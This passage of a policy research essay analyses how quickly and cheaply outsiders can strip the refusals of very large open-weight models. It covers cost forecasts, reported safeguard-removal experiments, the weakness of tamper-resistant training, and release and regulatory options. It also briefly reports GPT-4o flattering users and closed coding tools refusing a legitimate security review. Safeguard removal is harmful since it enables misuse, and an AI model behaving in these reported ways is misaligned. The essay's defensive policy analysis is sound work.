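Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI to help with the operation. These are linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers at least eleven tools, so it is evidence that terrorists and other violent people use AI, but not that they use stripped models.

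### Why are there so few known cases?

The lack of known attacks with stripped models of K3's size could mean that the difficulty of training prevents them. In the Taiwan case, a determined attacker wanted a model without refusals and had to settle for weak ones, but the obstacle was the hardware needed to run a stronger model. The attacker could have downloaded a stripped model rather than train one, so the difficulty of training probably made little difference.

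Demand could also be low, as the sceptics argue. Stokel-Walker found thousands of models without refusals on Hugging Face, so people clearly want them, but many who download them may have no harmful purpose. A typical fraudster needs fluent messages in many languages, which a small model can write.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that attackers have easier alternatives. In the Talos logs, the cases of the four hacking groups and the reselling of Grok, attackers got what they wanted from models that other companies ran. Few people will pay $57 an hour to avoid such models while they can get help from them by falsely claiming to have permission.

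Poor detection is harder to rule out. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) summarises an Anthropic report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and scams to biological misuse. Anthropic could find these cases because it could monitor its own service, but nobody can do the same for a model on private chips. The Talos logs also came from tools that use cloud models, and investigators could study the four hacking groups only because each had left its AI systems open on the web. These methods would miss careful attackers who use private models.

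Misuse of private models could look rarer than it is because investigators may discover less of it. Nobody has measured the detection rates, but suppose investigators discover one in ten attacks that use a hosted model and one in a hundred that use a private one. If there were 100 attacks of each kind, they would know of ten that used a hosted model and only one that used a private model.

The models' recent release also explains part of the gap. K3's weights had been public for only about a month when CrowdStrike's study period ended, and K3.1 Pro's came out in November. Hadley notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence about misuse of K3 and almost no evidence about misuse of K3.1 Pro.

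These explanations lead to different predictions. If closed models are easier to use, attackers should move to stripped open ones once companies stop them from getting help by falsely claiming permission. If the barrier is the cost of running a large model, misuse should rise when somebody offers cheap access to a stripped one, as the Palo Alto startup began to do with GLM-5.3 in September 2026. If demand is low, neither change should make much difference. If misuse is happening undetected, stripped models should turn up on machines that police seize, long after the attacks.

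## How long will the barrier last for each new generation of models?

A very large model's refusals will probably be hard to remove for weeks or months after each release, or not at all if the developer helps outsiders prepare. Teaching a model a dangerous skill takes more computing, and the cost could keep small groups from doing it for several years. But smaller models, which are cheap to train, may reach the same ability before then.

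### A forecast in two parts

An attacker has to wait for working tools and then for a price they can afford. The wait for tools fell from as much as four months for Kimi K2 Thinking to zero for Kimi K3, so a reasonable guess for the next very large model is between zero and four months.

Once tools exist, a simple forecast divides the cost by the same factor, *r*, every year:

cost after *t* years = starting cost / *r*ᵗ

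Suppose a group has $10,000 and the job costs $200,000. At $7.10 per chip per hour, $200,000 would pay for about 37 training runs like the one LMSYS did on K3. The cost has to fall by a factor of 20 before the group can afford the job. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes log 20 / log *r* years. If only the hardware improves and *r* is 1.4, the group waits about nine years. If algorithms also improve and *r* is 4.2, it waits about two years.

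The last column of the table reverses the calculation and shows how much a job must cost today to stay above $10,000 for three years.

| What improves each year | *r* | Years for $200,000 to fall to $10,000 | Price today to stay above $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, cautious rate | 1.4 | 8.9 | $27,000 |
| Hardware, latest estimate | 1.49 | 7.5 | $33,000 |
| Hardware, software and data, rough guess for fine-tuning | 2 | 4.3 | $80,000 |
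| Hardware and algorithms, from training from scratch | 4.2 | 2.1 | $741,000 |

A four-month tooling lag adds little to any of these waits, but for a cheap job it can be the only wait. Anthropic's first attempt to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards used $4,400 of chip time. A group with $10,000 could already afford that and would only have to wait for the tools.

The formula also covers only the cost of computing. If $20,000 of the $200,000 pays experts to write training data, cheaper chips can never bring the total below $20,000, let alone to $10,000. The group would have to wait until somebody shares the data or AI models can write it reliably.

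### Where the rates come from

*Chip performance per dollar*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year between 2023 and 2025. The plausible range is 36 to 66 percent, so assuming a yearly growth factor of 1.4 is cautious.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An attacker waiting for cheaper computing could therefore see almost no change for more than a year. Epoch AI based its estimates on purchase prices and the chips' theoretical top speeds, whereas most attackers would rent chips and run them well below those speeds.

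The rate of 4.2 is 1.4 multiplied by a factor of 3 for better algorithms. That factor comes from research such as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on one scale, finds a somewhat higher rate.

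Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for this rate, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be 60-fold. Combined with Epoch's hardware rate, a 10-fold annual improvement would cut the cost of the $200,000 job to $10,000 in 13 months, and a 60-fold annual improvement would do so in eight.

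### Why fine-tuning may not get cheaper as fast

All these estimates of algorithmic progress concern training a model from scratch. Much of that progress can't help somebody who starts from a finished model.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computing the training then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

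Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they could explain to these two changes. Their largest model had only 29 million weights, so applying the result to the biggest training runs means extrapolating very far.

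A person who fine-tunes K3 can't make either change again, because Moonshot chose the model's design, size and amount of training text before training it, and the downloaded model already includes the gains.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example that helps separate the gains that carry over. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a model with similar scores now costs $73 to train, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The writer, who reports having no experience of training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8.

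Cheaper hardware and more efficient use of chips also help with fine-tuning. Together they account for a factor of 15 over seven years, or about 1.5 a year. If better data helps fine-tuning as much as it helped here, the yearly factor rises to 2, which is the rough guess in the table. This guess rests on one person's estimates for one small model but, unlike 4.2, it leaves out the gains that a fine-tuner can't repeat.

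The true rate of progress in fine-tuning could still be higher. Fine-tuning methods are newer than pre-training methods and may have more room to improve. LoRA and QLoRA, for example, cut the memory that fine-tuning needs. Epoch AI notes that existing estimates don't fully capture progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much computing they use for it.

### Sudden gains from better software

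A steady yearly rate also leaves out the largest gain so far. Workshop Labs' final software trained K2 Thinking about 18 times as fast as existing libraries. A job that cost $200,000 with those libraries would cost about $10,900 with the new software. Better hardware would then bring the price below $10,000 in three months, instead of the nine years it would take starting from $200,000.

Gains of this kind can't continue every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that engineers might speed up a hasty first version 20-fold, but that after many months of work perhaps a 3-fold gain remains. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used 34 percent of its chips' speed in training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so software that used all of it would make training on the same chips 2.9 times as fast at most. Cursor achieved a 1.41-fold gain by rewriting part of a system that already worked well.

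The forecast should therefore start from the cost with good software. A price from the first weeks after a release may include a lot of waste, which one team can remove for everyone.

### How does the cost grow with the size of the model?

Most measurements come from small models, so a forecast for a large one needs a rule for scaling them up. A common choice is:

*C* = *C*₀ (*N* / *N*₀)ᵏ

Here *C*₀ is the known cost of changing a model with *N*₀ weights, and *C* is the predicted cost for one with *N* weights. If *k* is 0, the cost doesn't depend on size. If *k* is 1, a model twice as large costs twice as much to change, and if *k* is 2, it costs four times as much.

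The cost might grow with model size because a larger model usually takes more computing for each token of training text. It may also need more or less text before its behaviour changes. In a conventional model, computing per token grows in proportion to size, so *k* is 1 if the amount of text stays the same. A mixture-of-experts model can have a smaller *k*. *Kimi K2* reports 32 billion active weights out of a trillion, so each token takes less than five times as much computing as in a conventional model with 7 billion weights, although K2 is over 140 times as large.

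Researchers know very little about *k* in practice. Volkov's results on Llama 3 offer one clean comparison, because the same person removed refusals from two models in the same family. The model with 70 billion weights took 45 minutes and the one with 8 billion took five, so *k* was about 1. At that value, the cost would rise from $2.50 for the larger Llama to about $100 for K3. Anthropic spent $4,400 on GLM-5.3, which suggests that trial and error can cost far more than the formula predicts when it is based on a practised attacker's results.

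Software also changes *k*. The earlier prices for training the model with 6.9 billion weights and K2 Thinking on 300 million tokens give a *k* of 0.8 with the old libraries, but only 0.2 with Workshop Labs' software. Better software made the price depend much less on model size, at least for a fixed amount of text.

Safeguards could raise *k* if they made larger models need more text. No published study has measured this for models anywhere near a trillion weights. In Rathi and Radford's experiments with filtered training data, the computing needed to restore the missing knowledge grew more slowly than the computing used for pre-training. Developers often increase training text in proportion to model size, so pre-training computing grows with the square of size. If that pattern held, *k* would be below 2.

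The next table estimates what retraining K3 would cost if Moonshot had filtered its training data as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs. It scales up the $200 estimate for retraining their 6.9-billion-weight model, then applies the forecast.

| *k* | Cost for K3 today | Years to reach $10,000 at *r* = 1.4 | At *r* = 2 | At *r* = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
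| 1 | $81,000 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | 15.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

The uncertainty about *k* matters at least as much as the uncertainty about *r*. The cost stays above $10,000 for three years only if *k* is at least 0.8 at the slowest rate, or at least 1.4 at the fastest. The $200 attack restored only part of the missing knowledge, so the true costs should be higher in every row.

### Growth in size against growth in tooling

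The largest open-weight model grew from 1 trillion weights in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026. Active weights grew slightly faster, from 32 billion to 104 billion. Meanwhile, Workshop Labs, a small team, sped up its own training software by a factor of about 53 within months. Better tools reduced the cost of training far more than the growth in model size increased it.

But models can keep growing after the software has reached its limit. If their size rises 2.8-fold a year and cost rises in proportion, this growth would cancel an 18-fold gain in less than three years and a 53-fold gain in less than four, unless chips also improved.

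The forecast therefore depends on whether an attacker always wants the newest model or is willing to wait for an old one. The cost of the same job on the newest model changes by a factor of 2.8ᵏ / *r* each year. If *k* is 1, that cost doubles every year when *r* is 1.4, rises by 40 percent when *r* is 2, and falls by a third when *r* is 4.2. So the newest model could become steadily harder to change even as each older model becomes easier to change.

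One year is too short to establish a growth rate for open models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a large increase in the next generation would not be surprising. Better tools have to keep up with that growth only if attackers need the largest model.

### Smaller models catch up

An attacker may not need to train a very large model, because a smaller one will often reach the same ability later. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a doctoral-level science test cost about 30 cents a question to run. Less than 18 months later, another model from the same company matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

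The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price initially fell 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest this is because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

These are prices for running models, and they fall for reasons that don't help an attacker with training, such as competition and cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. It found that efficiency still improved about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this improvement to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger, better one.

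K3 needs about 65 times the memory of a 24 GB home graphics card. If the model size needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a model as capable as K3 would fit on such a card after 3.8 years. If it fell by a factor of 13 each year, this would take 1.6 years, though the price of an ability probably falls faster than the model size needed for it.

Direct comparisons suggest a shorter wait. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home graphics card trail the world's best models by a year or less on several general measures. K3 was behind the best closed models when it was released in July 2026, so if the pattern holds, a model that runs at home should match K3 on such measures by about July 2027. Removing that model's refusals with existing tools would cost a few dollars.

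Benchmarks may exaggerate how fully small models catch up. Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games, and developers can train models to do well on tests without making them as good at other work. Small models also have less room to store facts, and the smallest Llama model did much worse than the largest on FAR.AI's biology questions. Explaining the appeal of training a very large model, addiefoote8 wrote that much interesting behaviour "just doesn't exist in 8B parameter models". Small models will probably replace K3 for hacking sooner than for tasks that depend on rare knowledge, because when hacking they can look up information and test their own work.

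For many attackers, capable small models are likely to end the protection before the large model becomes cheap enough to train. The wait for such a small model is one to four years, which is shorter than most of the waits for the $200,000 job to become affordable.

### What could make the barrier last longer?

An unusual model design makes existing tools less useful. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 keeps a fixed-size record of earlier text and overwrites it with every token. LMSYS had built its software for older models, whose records never changed and so could be stored and reused safely. Moonshot and five other companies helped LMSYS adapt the software, and a small team on its own would have needed much longer.

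Poor documentation would add to the delay. Moonshot avoided this problem with K3 by publishing training code and a technical report, which is 47 pages long according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Another developer could release only the weights, in an unfamiliar compressed format, and the code for running them. Outsiders would then have to work out how to train the model. This seems unlikely to become common, because developers publish weights partly so that customers can adapt them.

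The price forecast can fail when chips are scarce, as has already happened. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that the rent for the four-year-old H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in a month because companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. That 22 percent rise cancelled about six months of improvement at Epoch's hardware rate. An H200 cost $4.56 an hour, so a machine with eight rented for about $36 an hour instead of the $24 assumed earlier. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 percent from October.

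Rents rise and fall, and the H100's ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3 within those 30 days. A shortage that lasted for years would matter much more, because it could keep *r* near 1 even as chips improved.

### What would show the forecast wrong?

The estimate of the tooling lag needs to be tested on a model with a new design whose developer gave outsiders no head start. If nobody can train even an adapter for it after four months, the estimate is too short. K3.1 Pro isn't suitable for this test because it is K3 with more post-training.

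Prices for hosted training will give evidence about *r*. Fireworks AI charged about $65 for a small run on K3 in July 2026. By July 2027 the same run should cost $46 if *r* is 1.4, $33 if it is 2 and $15 if it is 4.2. A price that stayed at $65 or rose would contradict all three, though a change in the company's profit margin could also affect the price. Tinker's price for training Kimi K2.6 rose by 10 percent in July 2026, which is weak evidence against any steady fall.

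To measure *k*, researchers would have to apply the same safeguard to models of several sizes and record the cost of removing it from each. If *k* were well above 1.4 for models with a few billion to a few hundred billion weights, large models could stay expensive to change for more than three years, even at the fastest rate in the table.

The claim about smaller models is the easiest to check. British and American government testers ran K3 on a simulated company network in July 2026, and it reached step 17 of 32 on average. If no open model that fits on a home graphics card comes close to that by the end of 2027, smaller models are catching up more slowly in hacking than in the general tests, and the cost of using the largest models will matter for longer.

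## What should release decisions assume about the barrier?

A developer deciding whether to publish a very large model should assume that outsiders will be able to train it cheaply within months, and should treat the engineering difficulty as a short and uncertain delay. A delay helps most when attackers have to wait while defenders keep working, but engineering difficulty often slows both. Developers can gain time more reliably in other ways, such as by first offering the model through a monitored service.

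### Deciding for the tools of later years

A company that runs a closed model can correct its mistakes. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss, but every existing copy would still work.

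The developer therefore decides once whether to release a model, while the cost of changing that model keeps falling. When Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it could not have tested the model against Workshop Labs' training stack, which trained it about 18 times as fast as the existing libraries. Unless chips become scarce, removing a model's safeguards will probably never cost much more than it does in the week of release.

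A safeguard that works reduces harm for as long as people use the model, but a delay reduces harm only while it lasts. Suppose attackers would misuse a model at a constant rate for *L* months, until something better replaces it. If the difficulty of training delays them from removing safeguards by *d* months, and a share *s* of the misuse depends on removing those safeguards, the delay prevents *s* × *d*/*L* of the misuse.

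In Anthropic's trials with a false cover story, the intact GLM-5.3 failed to comply 36 percent of the time, so *s* might be 0.36. If friction delayed attackers by four months and the model were replaced after a year, friction would prevent 12 percent of the misuse. A developer who mistook friction for a permanent safeguard would expect it to prevent all 36 percent. Friction prevents none of the misuse if working tools exist on release day, as they did for adapter training on Kimi K3, and the attacker can afford them.

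### Is the delay useful to defenders?

Even a delay of a few months could matter if defenders use it. A company can start searching its own software for weaknesses with the original model on the day it is released, while an attacker who needs a copy with the safeguards removed has to wait. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every two months, a quarter would be left after four months.

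This works only if attackers need a copy with its safeguards removed. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Struppek and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Moonshot's next release, K3.1 Pro, without training. The difficulty of training also slows defenders who want to adapt a model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

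A few months are less useful in biology. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders because AI makes expert knowledge easier to get. Stricter screening would require many suppliers to cooperate and perhaps new laws, which is unlikely to happen within four months.

Closed models give defenders a longer warning than tooling delays do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, while the longest documented tooling lag for a trillion-parameter model was at most four months. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, anyone may soon be able to download a model that has it too. Anthropic used this kind of lead when it gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown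 software vulnerabilities.

A developer who wants a delay can also get one by releasing the weights later. Moonshot ran K3 as a service for eleven days before releasing the weights, and the British and American government testers published their assessment during that time. Holding back the weights stops everyone, including skilled attackers, from stripping the model's safeguards, whereas the difficulty of training stops only people who lack the skill or money. Defenders can meanwhile use the model through the service.

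### Removing the safeguards before release

Adam Hadley wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release. He knew of no major release with a published test of this kind, but OpenAI's gpt-oss study had appeared eleven months earlier. Wallace and colleagues write that the study's findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

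Thinking Machines did not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard. Before releasing Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, and a smaller version, it therefore fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. It found that these copies gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models already gave.

Neither test fully answers Hadley's question of how well the safeguards resist removal. Both companies removed the refusals themselves and then measured what the model could do, but they did not measure how much work an outsider would need to remove them.

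For a release decision, it is more useful to know what a model can still do after its safeguards are removed than how hard they are to remove, because removal will get easier as tools improve. The effort required is still worth recording. If developers measured it the same way for each new model, they could tell whether larger models are really harder to change.

The main objection is that developers would be judging their own work. Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on its own framework without outside oversight. Thinking Machines published its conclusion about the altered copies of Inkling but not their scores, so readers can't tell how close the decision was. An outside group could remove the safeguards instead. FAR.AI tested Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking before release, and has removed safeguards from many other models. Cost is a weak objection, since Anthropic's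 first attempt on GLM-5.3 used only $4,400 of chip time.

### Opening a model in stages

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that a model should become more open only as its developer shows that this is safe, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They also suggest that some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are now.

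Thinking Machines describes a possible order for releasing a model. A small group first uses it on the company's servers, then the public uses it there under monitoring, and the company releases the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate step because it lets customers adapt the model while the company keeps the weights and can cut off access. Security teams would get this access early, and approved safety researchers could also examine the model's internal workings.

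Staged release restrains only the developers that adopt it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, and within weeks of the model's release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The main effect of a staged release may then be that the careful company loses customers.

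Giving weights only to verified users is also fragile. If 500 organisations hold a copy and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39 percent. Legal terms don't prevent this. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

If a company offers hosted fine-tuning before it releases a model's weights, a customer could train an adapter that removes refusals and download it. The customer can't use the adapter elsewhere while the weights are private, but it will work as soon as they come out, so the attacker wouldn't have to wait for public tools that can fine-tune the model. The company can prevent this by keeping all adapters on its own servers until release, or by testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests with each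 adapter before customers can download it.

Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it would profit from the stage it recommends. It also offered Inkling's weights and hosted training together at launch, so Inkling did not test the full sequence. The company acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should justify each step or lead it to stop.

### Safeguards that are meant to survive training

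Tamper-resistant training deliberately tries to make models harder to fine-tune for harm. In a method called TAR, developers simulate fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model's refusals will survive real ones. In another, called SEAM, they train the model so that fine-tuning it for harm also damages its general abilities.

Stephen Casper estimated in 2025 that such techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred hostile training steps. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the rate at which models with these two safeguards gave harmful answers from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. The models they tested had at most 8 billion weights, so larger ones might behave differently. The safeguards also generally made the models worse at following ordinary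 instructions, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

Engineering friction and these safeguards both make training harder, so neither stops an attacker who can get harmful answers without training.

Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data works differently, because the attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes a thread on X in which Casper said the aim was to make models that are "not only safe off the shelf, but also resist harmful tampering". If the cost of restoring the knowledge grows in proportion to model size, restoring it to a filtered K3 would cost about $81,000 in computing today. A group with $10,000 would have to wait 1.5 to six years to afford it, and would still need the data.

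Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering can keep whole areas of science out of a model but does little about simple behaviours or narrow topics. Nobody knows whether it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and then have to start again. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed.

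Release decisions could therefore give some weight to the difficulty of training a very large model when its developer has thoroughly filtered its biology training data and shown that the missing knowledge is hard to restore. So far, researchers have shown this only for models hundreds of times smaller than K3.

### Duties for hosts and cloud companies

Hadley also wants legal duties for the companies between a published model and its users. He thinks companies that run models for others are particularly well placed to check customers who use stripped models on a large scale.

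For very large models, regulating cloud companies and model hosts has an advantage over trying to prevent safeguard removal. One person can remove the safeguards for everybody, but running each private copy of K3 still takes about sixteen H200 chips or their equivalent. Few people own that hardware, so most users have to go through a cloud company or a host. A law could require both to know who their large customers are, and require hosts to test the models they offer. Hosts now set their own rules and enforce them unevenly.

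However, most customers who rent sixteen chips are doing ordinary work, and a cloud company can't tell which model they are running without looking inside their machines. Banks and hospitals often choose open-weight models so that nobody else sees their data. A host in a country without such a law could also serve customers everywhere.

The duties would also become less effective as smaller models improve. If a model that runs on a home graphics card matches K3 by about July 2027, its users won't need a cloud company. A law passed now would mainly cover each generation of the largest models until smaller ones can do the same work.

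### Judging a model by what is already available

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases by marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and sources already make possible. The argument is that if people can already download an equally dangerous model, keeping another one private deprives honest users of it without stopping attackers.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model gives no material help beyond what other open-weight models offer. The company considered both Inkling's dangerous abilities and whether its accessibility, customisability, or handling of images and sound could make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. This is a rare case of a developer considering ease of modification in a release decision.

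Thinking Machines designed Inkling to be easy to modify. Tinker customers could train it at launch, and the compressed version runs on four B300 chips or eight H200s. The company therefore could not have relied on the difficulty of training to limit misuse.

Developers can misjudge a release's marginal risk if they compare only test scores. Suppose an existing model and a new one do equally well on a biology test, but it costs $200,000 to teach the old one a dangerous skill and $10,000 to teach the new one. A comparison of scores would show no added risk, even though many more groups can afford $10,000. A fair comparison would include the cost of modifying and running each model with the tools likely to exist a year later.

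Many small increases can also add up to a large one. If each new model were allowed to be 5 percent more dangerous than the last, the fifteenth could be more than twice as dangerous as the model before the first. Özcan and colleagues call the comparison a moving target. A developer can reduce this problem by also setting a fixed limit, such as the level at which a model gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat, and keeping to it whatever its competitors publish.

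### Is training software a release of its own?

Better training software can increase the danger from models that other companies have already published. Those companies have no say in whether the software is released and can't withdraw their weights in response, so the software's developers have to make their own decision about releasing it.

In March 2026, Workshop Labs held back its faster code for the biological safety check that addiefoote8 and a colleague described.

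It is unclear what the test showed or whether the code was released. Blockchain.News' *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* (2026) reported on 13 April that Workshop Labs was joining Thinking Machines.

Even if the test had found a danger, withholding the code might have achieved little. When several teams work on the same problem, one team can delay access only until another publishes. SiliconANGLE reported that Tinker had let the general public train Kimi K2 Thinking since December. People who wanted to work privately could use the slower libraries. In July, LMSYS released software for training K3 the same day the model's weights came out.

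Workshop Labs was still right to ask, and the earlier figures suggest its staff should have compared an attacker's total cost with and without the new code. Training K2 Thinking on 300 million tokens would cost about $5,500 with the old libraries and $300 with the new code. If the biology data cost another $30,000, the total would fall 15 percent, from $35,500 to $30,300. That supports the staff's expectation that the code would add little danger. The time saved might matter more, because a run would take half a day instead of nine and a half days, and an attacker could try many more times.

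Nobody can recall published code or weights, but code goes out of date. Software for training K2 Thinking can't train K3 without a lot of new work, while K2 Thinking's weights will remain as capable as they were at release. A short delay to test training software has little downside, and it is most worthwhile when the software would let people do privately what previously required a hosted service.

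Model developers make a similar choice when they decide what to publish with the weights. Moonshot released training infrastructure and a detailed report with K3, and helped other developers prepare. This was useful to customers, but a company that does this can't also cite a shortage of people who know how to train its model as a reason the model is safe.

### What friction costs researchers

The British government's AISI calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI", but warns that people can remove their safeguards quickly and cheaply. Thinking Machines argues that researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow models' refusals are.

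But safety researchers seem to have made little use of the largest open weights in 2025. They mostly worked with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. FAR.AI, for example, fine-tuned a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and left the full model for later. Casper and colleagues do cite some independent safety research that R1's release made possible.

One explanation is that smaller models are good enough for most safety research. In that case, the difficulty of training the largest models hardly hinders researchers, but publishing those models' weights does little to help them either. The other explanation is that researchers would use the largest models if they could train them. Early use of Tinker is some evidence for this. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* reports that teams at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit,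 had completed projects with it by the time it was announced. However, Tinker offered only Qwen and Llama models then.

The difficulty of training can hinder researchers more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one training run that works, while a researcher often has to compare many. Suppose a university group wants to train 20 versions of K2 Thinking on 100 million tokens each. This would cost about $36,600 and take 64 days on one machine with the old libraries, compared with $2,000 and three and a half days with Workshop Labs' code. Many groups could not afford the first budget, but a criminal business could easily afford the single run it needs.

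People who defend computer systems also need models they can adapt. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that asked coding tools based on two leading closed models to review the security of its own open-source project. Both tools refused, although one offered to continue with a less capable model. An open-weight model with fewer refusals would help such a team, but the difficulty of training very large models makes one harder to create.

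Developers have reason not to keep their models hard to train on purpose. Publishing a model in an unusual format with poor documentation would make many researchers give up, but determined attackers would get past it. If a model is too dangerous for outsiders to train, withholding the weights is the better choice.

### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the weights are open. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from preparing some of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of those models must also test them, including against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

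The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models. This threshold measures how much computing the developer used, not how easily others can modify the model. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the chip's top speed at 16-bit precision, that comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Yet the model fits on a single chip and is much easier to modify than K3.

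The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to considering how easily a model can be modified. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. For models with systemic risk, the code also says that safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It doesn't specify how much money or time an attack should take.

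EU rules place few duties on someone who removes a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the larger gpt-oss model, that threshold would be 700,000 chip-hours, whereas Anthropic's first attempt to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards took 2,200 chip-hours.

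In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also directed them to develop a classified process for measuring advanced hacking ability and to decide when a model has enough to count as a "covered frontier model". That test depends on the model's ability, not on whether the developer publishes the weights or how cheaply others could remove the safeguards or improve the model. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot also has no obligation to take part in a voluntary American review.

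China's main rules date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2025 and found that they mostly covered content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on the particular risks of advanced models.

In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the cybersecurity news site The Record describes a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November. According to the chairs, American companies like Chinese open-weight models partly because they are easy to customise. The chairs consider this reliance a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These proposals concern where a model comes from and who uses it, not how easily an attacker can remove its safeguards. The chairs also want the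 US to develop more open models, which attackers could download and modify too.
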